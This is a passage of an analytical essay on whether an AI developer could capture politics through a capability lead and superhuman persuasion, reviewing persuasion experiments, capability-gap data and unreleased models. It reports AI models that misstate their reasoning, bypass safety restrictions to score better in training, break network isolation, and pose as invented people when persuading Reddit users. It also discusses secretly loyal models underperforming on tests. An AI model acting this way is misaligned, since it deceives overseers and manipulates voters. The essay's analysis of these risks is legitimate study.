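Some argue that good reasons are legitimate whoever supplies them. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a standard position in bioethics that rational persuasion is always permissible because it respects people's capacity to reason. They also cite the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wanted political deliberation to have "no force except that of the better argument". Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* adds a reason for optimism. AI seems to persuade mainly by supplying information, so what it can convince people of should depend on what anyone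 can reasonably claim about reality, and voters might end up better informed.

People who hold this view can also point out that if the only way to equalise influence is to silence the side with more to say, voters lose true information. And citizens have never had equal influence. Someone who campaigns every weekend has more than someone who stays at home, and the person at home has no grounds for complaint. On this view, a democracy should give people an equal opportunity to influence others, whatever use they make of it.

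But exclusive access is itself an inequality of opportunity, because the rival campaign did not choose to go without the best AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns with the most capable systems could beat "rivals with stronger cases". This can happen, and Habermas's ideal can fail, even if everyone tells the truth. Suppose there are eight sound arguments for candidate A and twelve for candidate B, all equally weighty. In the time a voter is willing to give, A's AI presents all eight, while B's volunteers present three. The voter comes away favouring the candidate with the weaker case.

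Some philosophers would object even if the stronger case won. Kolodny objects to subordination, in which some people stand as inferiors to others. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) compares this with domination, the central worry of his own tradition in philosophy, republicanism. Republicans count people as dominated when someone has unchecked power over their choices, even if that person never uses it. Kolodny's ideal likewise entails avoiding "rule by a will other than one's own". Republicans would therefore object to a developer that could decide any election, even if it had never interfered in one. Stead and Hobbs, by contrast, say that AI-derived power causes harm only when someone uses it to disempower others.

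The obvious objection is that this argument would condemn too much. A uniquely gifted politician, or the only good newspaper in a small country, has far more influence than anyone else, and few people would call that a wrong. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that equal political rule is in "stark tension" with people's very unequal ability to contribute competently to government decisions, but he does not think this is fatal to democracy. Defenders of equality can answer that talent is scattered, whereas a first developer could own the best persuader and run it in millions of conversations at once. Unlike a gifted politician's advantage, the developer's would come from ownership and would not end with retirement.

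The strongest part of the equality argument is its narrow claim that reasons deserve authority only when the other side has a real chance to answer them. An unequal contest is not always capture, though, since parties with much more money than their rivals have won elections and later lost them. Truthful but unequal persuasion makes an election less fair, but it becomes part of capture only if it keeps working until voters can no longer remove the winner from power.

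### Tests that outsiders could apply

**Disclosure.** Would the influence still work if people knew who was behind it and why? Researchers could tell a random half of an assistant's users that its developer favours candidate A, then compare how far each half shifts towards A. If the effect disappears among those who know, it probably depended on concealment. This would not be conclusive, because people may also distrust good arguments from a source they know to be partisan.

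The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked how much an influencer would have to reveal. Must a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets also explain the psychology that makes them effective? Susser and colleagues think not, because people can roughly guess why the warnings are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking instead. This suggests that political AI should first disclose its sponsor and purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing an AI's manipulative tactics. This could also help users, but it might miss a secret sponsor if everything the AI says is true.

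**Equal access.** Could the rival campaign have had the same systems, at the same time and on the same terms? An auditor could send matched requests on behalf of both campaigns and have judges rate the answers without knowing which campaign each was for. This could expose the better advice in the second case, and perhaps the accidental lean in the third. It would not reveal an unreleased model that the developer used privately. It might also fail to detect a well-hidden loyalty, as the rivals' tests do in Kastner's scenario.

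**Reversibility.** One test of capture is whether voters could remove the group at the next election if most of them wanted to. A change of governing party does not show that they could, since both parties might depend on the same developer. It would be more reassuring to see the developer lose a fight over a government contract or a law.

A majority opposed to the developer also has to be able to form. If the developer controlled most of what voters heard, such a majority might never form, and the lack of opposition would be little evidence against capture. The test therefore has to include whether critics can reach voters through channels the developer does not control.

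Of the three tests, only reversibility bears directly on capture, but its result may not be clear until it is too late, because a government that keeps winning may simply be popular. Failing the disclosure or equal access test does not prove capture, but the failure can be visible before the first vote, while an election can still correct the problem.

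## Would the first developer have the technology to itself?

Parties, newspapers and voters use whatever AI they can buy or download, so a developer with an unreleased system could have much better AI than any political campaign, even if its closest rival had an equally good system. But that rival could offer its own system to the developer's political opponents. To capture politics alone, a developer would have to be well ahead of other developers too.

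### How a small lead could become a large one

Suppose companies A and B improve their AI along the same path, with B four months behind. How much this hurts B depends on how much A achieves in four months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a capabilities index. It finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, B is about 5 points behind. If A's AI takes over the research and A improves nine times as fast, B ends up 42 points behind, although the delay is still four months.

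The factor of nine comes from a forecast by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, about a situation nobody has observed. He gives a 40% chance that better software alone produces three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, Forethought concludes, a four-month lead would be huge, comparable to the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor. On Epoch's index, 42 points is more than the gap between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

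B would start to close the gap once its own AI could do the research. A would therefore have limited time to use its advantage or extend it. Forethought suggests that A could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their training runs.

Forethought also expects fewer companies to stay near the front. The cost of developing a leading model grows about 2.5-fold each year, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons, which could give the merged project a lead of many years. Other trends favor more competition. Four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, and thieves could copy a leading model. Forethought finds these trends less convincing overall. Falling costs, for example, often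 let poorer groups match a leading model one or two years later, which would be too late if the leader needed only a few months.

### How closely the others follow

GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for 352 days. The next 17 models to take the top place, between February 2024 and June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest of these, at 98 days. Epoch counts a new leader whenever a model scores higher, even if the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so some of these leads were really a little longer.

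The seven-week median is for models, though, and OpenAI often beat its own top model. Epoch's list of record-holders shows that OpenAI had the top model for roughly 94% of the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026. Google had it for the rest, in two periods of about two and three weeks. OpenAI's total time in the lead matters more for politics than the median, because a company that replaces its own best model is still ahead.

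But OpenAI's lead was small. At the start of June 2026, its best model scored 161.7 and Anthropic's scored 157.7, a gap of four points, or about three and a half months of progress at the usual pace. Claude Fable 5 then put Anthropic ahead by less than one point, or about three weeks.

Outsiders are not far behind either. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it from a campaign the developer dislikes. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

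Four months is a rough figure. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, puts the range at three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It warns that the gap in everyday use could be different, because the standard tests use simple setups, while developers train their models to work with particular software tools. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

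The industry's behaviour also suggests that leads are short. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals and other institutions to impose restraint on everyone. A company would have less need to ask for such restraint if it believed it was two years ahead.

### What developers keep to themselves

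Epoch's rankings consist almost entirely of released models, so they reveal little about what companies have in-house. In an early example cited by Forethought, Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 but didn't release it until June. Such delays come from ordinary testing and preparation, but in 2026 companies also held models back because they considered them dangerous.

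In April, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners because of its hacking ability, and an executive said the company had never formally planned to release that version generally (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026)). The partners used it to find and fix software flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that a few months of privileged access can have large practical effects, though it does not prove that Mythos caused the increase.

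The government sometimes decided who got access. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI expected wider availability within weeks, and Epoch dates the model's release to about two weeks later. A company trying to capture politics would want its exclusive access to last and to stay hidden from officials, but this restriction was brief and officials knew about it.

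Some models may never be released. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release "Model 2", which it described as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. Staff were using it heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called this routine, since it trains many experimental versions that it never intends to sell. A developer can also release a model without all of its abilities. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly in September but to reserve its strongest hacking capabilities for trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

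By late November, the gap between internal and public models seemed to have grown. Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays the report, including the claim that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. An Anthropic mathematician reportedly used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Presenting a proof doesn't mean other mathematicians have accepted it, but the OpenAI results alone suggest that its internal models can do things its public models can't. Both companies were discussing whether to keep future leading models for internal use only, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased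 AI models, Axios reports*.

This is good evidence that developers can be well ahead of the public without an intelligence explosion, but much weaker evidence that one developer can be well ahead of the rest, because at least two companies have such models. The companies were worried about hacking and loss of control, and the reports don't show that the unreleased models are unusually persuasive.

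According to the Axios report, some of these models give misleading accounts of their reasoning and bypass safety restrictions to score better in training. A company that can't trust a model enough to sell it would take a large risk by asking it to run a secret political campaign.

### Who inside the company has access

A chief executive does not automatically control their company's technological lead. Many employees currently use the strongest models, and some talk to journalists, as the Axios report shows. An executive who wanted to use an unreleased model to influence an election would have to hide this from colleagues who work with the same model every day.

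Forethought expects this protection to weaken. Researchers need access to the best models because they do the research, but once AI systems do it, a company could restrict those models to a few senior people. Executives could also demand unmonitored access for themselves, arguing that it makes them more productive or reduces legal risk.

Executives might not need a separate model, because they influence who gets computing power, and the same model can do much better with more of it. OpenAI's o1 went from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics competition when given more computing power per question. Ordinary employees could therefore use the same model as their chief executive and still get much worse results. Forethought also worries that leaders could hide how good their systems are, for example by having a secretly loyal model do badly on tests. When it published its analysis in April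 2025, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

### Comparing a lead with the election calendar

The United States elects a president every 48 months. Suppose a developer gains a lead at a random time, and needs to campaign with its superior AI for the last two months before the vote. For a lead of L months to be useful, it must begin at least two months before election day, but no more than L months before it, or it will have ended by then. The developer therefore has L − 2 months in which its lead could usefully begin, and the chance that it does is

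(L − 2) / 48.

For congressional elections, which take place every 24 months, the chance is twice as high.

| Length of lead | Covers a presidential campaign | Covers a congressional campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 0% | 0% |
| Four months | 4% | 8% |
| Seven months | 10% | 21% |
| One year | 21% | 42% |
| Two years | 46% | 92% |

The two-month figure is an assumption. A chatbot conversation can take only minutes, so a developer with a very popular chatbot might reach enough voters in a few weeks. Building trust takes longer, and the Omega Team in Tegmark's story spends about two years on it. If the developer needed six months, a four-month lead would never be long enough, and a seven-month lead would cover a presidential campaign only about 2% of the time.

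However, a developer could choose its timing by saving its best system for an election year, although its rivals would be catching up while it waited. A company that keeps regaining the lead, as OpenAI did, also has a good chance of being ahead on any given election day. For that company, the size of its lead on the day matters more than how long any one model stays ahead.

Influence over officials depends less on the calendar, because a legislature can pass a law in any month it sits and a president can sign an order on any day. In Kastner's scenario, OpenBrain's short lead only has to last until the President agrees to a single national project that shuts out its rivals. This may be the most plausible way to turn a short lead into a long one, but it requires the government to favour the leading developer instead of stopping it.

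### When a few months could be enough

People who take political capture seriously can reply that the length of a lead matters less than how much AI improves during it. Davidson argued on the AI safety podcast AXRP that people who control powerful AI and deny it to their opponents could gain a big strategic advantage in political manoeuvring (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). He was discussing heads of state who gradually dismantle the checks on their power, but the argument also applies to a company. If a company's four-month lead amounted to three years of AI progress, its opponents would face strategies designed by an AI far better than theirs.

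Such an AI could also work very fast. Forethought calculates that an AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops does 30 days of human thinking in a day. It could plan a campaign, draft the bills and prepare an argument for every legislator within a week. But voters would still need time to listen and courts to hear cases, and election dates would not change. A short, very large lead would therefore help most with decisions that a few people can make quickly.

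For the reply to hold, AI would first have to do nearly all of the research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but people supervise the work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, and even a doubling would be far short of the ninefold acceleration in Davidson's estimate. If people still have to do a small part of the research, and the rest has to wait for them, AI may lead a large share of the work and speed it up only modestly.

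Faster research should also lead to faster progress in capabilities. Epoch describes its index as rising linearly since September 2024. At nine times the usual pace, the top score would rise by more than 10 points a month, which outsiders would easily notice if companies released the results. If companies kept their best models to themselves, outsiders would have to rely on reports about internal models or look for unusually large jumps when a company released a new one.

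One company would also have to get well ahead of the others. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all automated their research within a few weeks of one another, each might be far ahead of the public but only moderately ahead of its rivals. A growing gap in capability between the first company and the second would be much stronger evidence for premise 1 than fast progress by all the companies.

The leader would also have to avoid pausing development. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). At the usual pace of progress, an eleven-day pause sets a developer back little. If progress were nine times faster, the developer would lose the equivalent of about 100 days at the usual pace, and a less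 careful rival a week or two behind could take the lead.

Finally, the extra capability would have to include political skill. The tests Epoch added to its collection in mid-2026 cover subjects such as cybersecurity, forecasting and physics. A company could be 42 points ahead on tests like these but have a much smaller advantage in changing people's minds, especially if developers can train cheap models to persuade almost as well.

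## Can AI out-persuade the best humans?

A company whose AI is far ahead in science and programming gains little in an election if a good canvasser can still change more minds. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) directly compared AI with skilled humans in four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI.

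In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policy positions. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told them to rely on facts and evidence, which had worked best in earlier research.

### The human opponents

The researchers tested the AI against four groups of people, three of them chosen for their skill or experience in persuasion. The first was 132 ordinary people from an online survey panel. The second came from a four-round tournament among 1,154 others, of whom roughly the best tenth were invited to compete against the AI. The third was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, so they could choose topics that suited them. The fourth was 19 canvassers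 from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary people competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

Every group lost to the AI:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 conversations during the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
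| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them which of their past conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point in them. After coaching, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasion effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. The last row of the table compares the coached debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. The AI had led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points on that measure, so coaching closed at most about a third of the gap.

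An average could hide a few brilliant persuaders, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Because each person held only a few conversations, the researchers adjusted these estimates towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three people's estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 such estimates.

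The AI's lead was largest among the people hardest to win over. It was 8.7 points among those who started out fairly opposed to the policy, compared with 3.7 points among those who started out fairly favourable.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for that charity. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Participants who talked with a canvasser gave about 7p more than the comparison group, and those who talked with the AI gave about 21p more. The threefold ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI's lead of about 15p is more certain, with a margin of error of roughly 3p.

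Linch thinks this experiment's results are overstated, because people may treat a fraction of a pound very differently from a real donation. The canvassers also had to type, which most canvassers don't do.

### The AI won by saying more

The AI lost its lead only when researchers limited both the length and speed of its replies. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AIs write replies of about human length and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. These AIs did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points.

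Import AI called the overall results "definitive" and described the limits on the AI as "artificial constraints". They are artificial in a text chat, but a similar limit would apply to everyone in speech, because the AI's average reply would take two minutes to say aloud at about 150 words a minute. The AI might therefore have a smaller lead over a human in a phone call or on a doorstep, although these experiments didn't test that.

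Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues favour an explanation based on the model's speed. It can recall relevant facts and write them down almost instantly, so its replies are long and contain many claims that sound checkable, such as a cost, a date or the result of a trial. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. On this explanation, a reader with only a few minutes and no help with research sees many reasons on one side and few on the other, and changes their rating.

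Several findings support this. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted nearly 90% of the differences in persuasion, and was a better predictor than the number of words. When the researchers slowed the AI down, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Human persuaders who relied on stories or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

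However, the number of claims cannot explain everything. The coaching figures imply that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with the slowed-down AI, which made 12. The debaters must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing better arguments. The experiment also changed the length and speed of the AI's replies together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

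*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two survey experiments in which chatbots based on seven leading models changed political attitudes more than standard human campaign advertisements did. Chatbots that gave more explicit sources and numbers did not achieve larger shifts, but those that urged people to act did. These results about tactics are correlations, and a chatbot might cite more numbers to people who are resisting it. They are still a reason to doubt that only facts make chatbots persuasive.

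The rules of the contest matter more if speed is the AI's main advantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-generated text, and humans could not start typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign could give its staff prepared answers to paste, which might reduce the AI's advantage, or it could give them an AI to use.

### Why earlier studies found a draw

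A year earlier, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, the latest from May 2025. To compare studies that used different scales, they converted each result into Hedges' g:

g = (average for AI − average for humans) / standard deviation,

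with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary.

The combined result put AI ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, AI's lead would be 0.6 points, and less than three points at the top of the range.

Seven of the twelve comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single written message, and three of its seven studies tested GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. AI can't write more than a human when both are limited to one short message, so the slowed-down AI's result would lead us to expect a draw. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, likewise reports that GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as professional consultants' messages.

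The format is probably only part of the reason. The other five comparisons in the meta-analysis were conversations, and the overall average was still close to zero. Hölbling and colleagues did find that AI performed better against humans in conversation once they accounted for the topic and the model. But they fitted five factors to only twelve results, and warn that such an analysis can find patterns in noise. Newer models and better instructions may explain the rest of the change.

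### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

We can't infer from AI beating humans that the first developer's AI would beat everyone else's. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compared AIs with one another and included no human persuaders. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average.

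The researchers varied the model's size, its post-training, its instructions, and how much information it had about the person. They measured size by the computing power used in the model's initial training. Post-training is the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a huge body of text.

| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
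| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Persuasion training for open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same training method for companies' own models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The successful persuasion training used a second AI, called a reward model. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the reader's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model chose one. A simpler method, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations, did not reliably make them more persuasive.

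Psychological profiling, which often features in popular accounts of AI persuasion, added very little here. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and some also received details such as age, education and party. No method of using this information added more than one point. Telling the model to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

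Personal information may have had little effect because profiling does not work well, or because a model can get the information it needs from a person's replies. The experiment could not test what an AI might do with years of someone's private conversations, which a large developer might hold.

### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims from these conversations, and tested its ratings against professional fact-checkers' ratings. The AI rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But most changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. OpenAI's newer post-training increased persuasion by 3.5 points but lowered the share of accurate claims by about 13 percentage points.

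In the 500 conversations that, according to the researchers' statistical model, combined the most persuasive conditions, the AI moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. It made about 22 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

Inaccurate claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A developer would therefore not always have to give up honesty to gain influence, but would be tempted to keep adding claims after the good ones had run out.

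Voters may not notice when a persuader makes inaccurate claims. In the contests with human experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people thought the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the humans, and others were much less accurate.

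### From opinions to actions

Political power depends on what people do, and changing their opinions may not change their actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Across two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

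The researchers then found no clear relationship between how much an AI changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18, which is well within the range of chance. Instructions to provide information about the issue were among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though they still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Signing rose most, by 23.7 points, when the AI could mix all the strategies, including helping people plan when and how they would act.

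The correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so someone whose opinion changed may still have been more likely to sign. All eight strategies also worked about equally well at getting signatures, which left little variation to predict. It is safer to conclude that a ranking of AIs by how well they change opinions is a poor guide to which would be best at getting people to act.

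Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. A campaign could use the first effect to win over opponents and the second to get its supporters to act. Since these experiments had no human persuaders, the donation contest is still the main evidence that AI is better than professionals at getting people to act.

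Persuasion also fades, so a developer that wanted to keep voters on its side would have to keep talking to them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues returned to people who had taken part in the policy conversations five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. The donation experiment's effect had disappeared after about four and a half months.

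### Could one developer keep the advantage?

A persuasive AI gives no edge over opponents who have a similar one, so the chance of political capture depends on how easily rivals can copy whatever makes the best AI so persuasive.

An advantage from size would be hard to copy, since few organisations can afford the largest models. But it would also be small. On the trend that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found, a developer that uses r times as much computing power as its rivals gains about

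1.59 × log₁₀(r) points.

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, so a developer would need about two million times as much to get 10 points ahead this way. Among the models that companies had trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable advantage for larger ones.

Better training gives larger gains, and outsiders can do some of it. The researchers applied their reward model to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg concludes that people can make very small models as persuasive as "massive, proprietary AI systems".

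That is true of the version they matched, but OpenAI had a better one by then. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, and the improvement came from post-training that OpenAI has not disclosed. A leading developer could make more discoveries like this and keep them secret. The reward model added little to the companies' own models, so rivals could not rely on it to catch up.

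The other scarce ingredient might be data. Training a reward model requires conversations and a record of how far each one changed the person's mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts, partly because others could use the rest to train persuasive AI. But a national party could afford to pay people for new conversations. At the £12 an hour that these researchers paid participants, 56,283 conversations of 15 minutes each would cost about £170,000, plus fees and computing. The party would find it much harder to learn how people voted months after a conversation, or to study the same people for years, but a developer with a popular chatbot might be able to do both.

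On current evidence, a wealthy rival could probably get most of the best AI's persuasive ability, at least in short text conversations. The leader might stay a few points ahead through better training. A much larger lead would require a kind of persuasion that has not appeared in these experiments.

### Is there a ceiling?

If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, the amount of time people give it limits how persuasive it can be. The unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the slowed-down one and was 4.2 points more persuasive. Suppose tripling the number of claims again, to about 111, would add another 4 points. The AI's replies in a typical six-turn conversation already come to about 1,800 words, which take seven or eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Three times as much text would take more than 20 minutes to read, while the typical conversation lasted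 14 minutes, including the time the person spent writing.

An AI could fit more claims into fewer words, but people can absorb only so many. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also mention theories that psychology limits how far anyone can change another person's mind. They think the most important obstacle may be that few people want long, demanding political conversations with an AI unless they are paid.

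How firm the ceiling is depends on why messages with more claims are more persuasive, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say they cannot determine from their data. Each claim might add a little weight, in which case the reader's time is the limit. People might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, a habit they could unlearn. Or most claims might have no effect, and a long list might simply be more likely to include the one argument that matters to that person. In that case, a superintelligence that could predict which argument would work might need only that one. The third explanation would leave the most room for improvement and make knowledge of the person far more valuable than it has been so far.

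Other people expect AI to use methods other than argument. The LessWrong post *my brush with superhuman persuasion* concludes from an informal experiment that bribery and blackmail work better than convincing anyone that a request is good. It predicts that AI will become vastly superhuman by learning people's secrets, fears and desires. Blackmail is coercion rather than persuasion, but it could still win a vote in a legislature, and limits on how much people can read would not prevent it. But its victims would know they had been blackmailed, which makes it risky to use on thousands of people.

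Experiments may also underestimate what current models can do, because researchers follow ethical rules that a political conspirator would ignore. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's test, contractors rated arguments written in the style of the forum, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. Researchers in Zurich later ran the model on the forum itself, without telling users, and it seems to have reached the 98th percentile. In some comments it posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The two tests measured different things, so these lies may not explain the higher score, but they show that a model will use methods that most laboratory studies rule out.

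Despite this, Linch rates current AI as less persuasive than the contests with experts suggest. In an October 2026 article, Linch sorts persuasive ability into four rough levels: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the best humans (such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy and Bill Clinton at talking politics in person), and superhuman persuasion. Linch puts AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional, with moderate uncertainty.

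Part of the difference comes from Linch's broad definition of persuasion, which covers abilities that a 14-minute chat about a policy does not test. The rest comes from Linch giving more weight to the real world than to the experiments, and seeing less AI persuasion there than a professional-level persuader should produce. But AI could have the ability and still have little visible effect, because few people choose to debate politics with it or because nobody has yet seriously tried to use it for persuasion.

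Premise 2 requires AI to reach the highest of Linch's four levels. The experiments show that AI beats strong human persuaders when both argue by text with strangers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that experienced politicians and negotiators, or someone the listener already knows and trusts, might do better than the persuaders they recruited.

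## Can persuasive AI swing an election?

Persuading voters in an election is harder than persuading people in a text conversation about policy. Most voters already have a view of the main candidates, several campaigns compete for their attention, and nobody pays them to listen. Premise 3 is that AI would still change enough votes to decide who governs.

### What conversations did to voters in three countries

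Besides their American experiment with chatbots for Harris and Trump, Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. In each, they randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Gap in candidate preference (points out of 100) | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
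| Gap in stated votes for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski (percentage points) | 3.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Gap in stated votes for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki (percentage points) | 2.2 | 9.8 | 6.3 |

Each gap compares people who talked with opposing chatbots, so a campaign with the only chatbot would gain roughly half as much. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2025), a Cornell University press release, puts the effect on opposition voters in Canada and Poland at about 10 points, which seems to be the full gap. Among people who talked with the chatbot supporting Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, the share intending to vote for him rose by 5.0 percentage points from before the conversation. The chatbot supporting his Conservative opponent, Pierre Poilievre, raised Poilievre's share by 7.2 points, or by only 2.5 when the researchers told it not to use facts.

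David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in an AFP report carried by Vanguard that about one in 25 respondents in the United States changed their stated vote, as did roughly one in ten in Canada and Poland. These are shares of all respondents, including those who already supported the chatbot's candidate.

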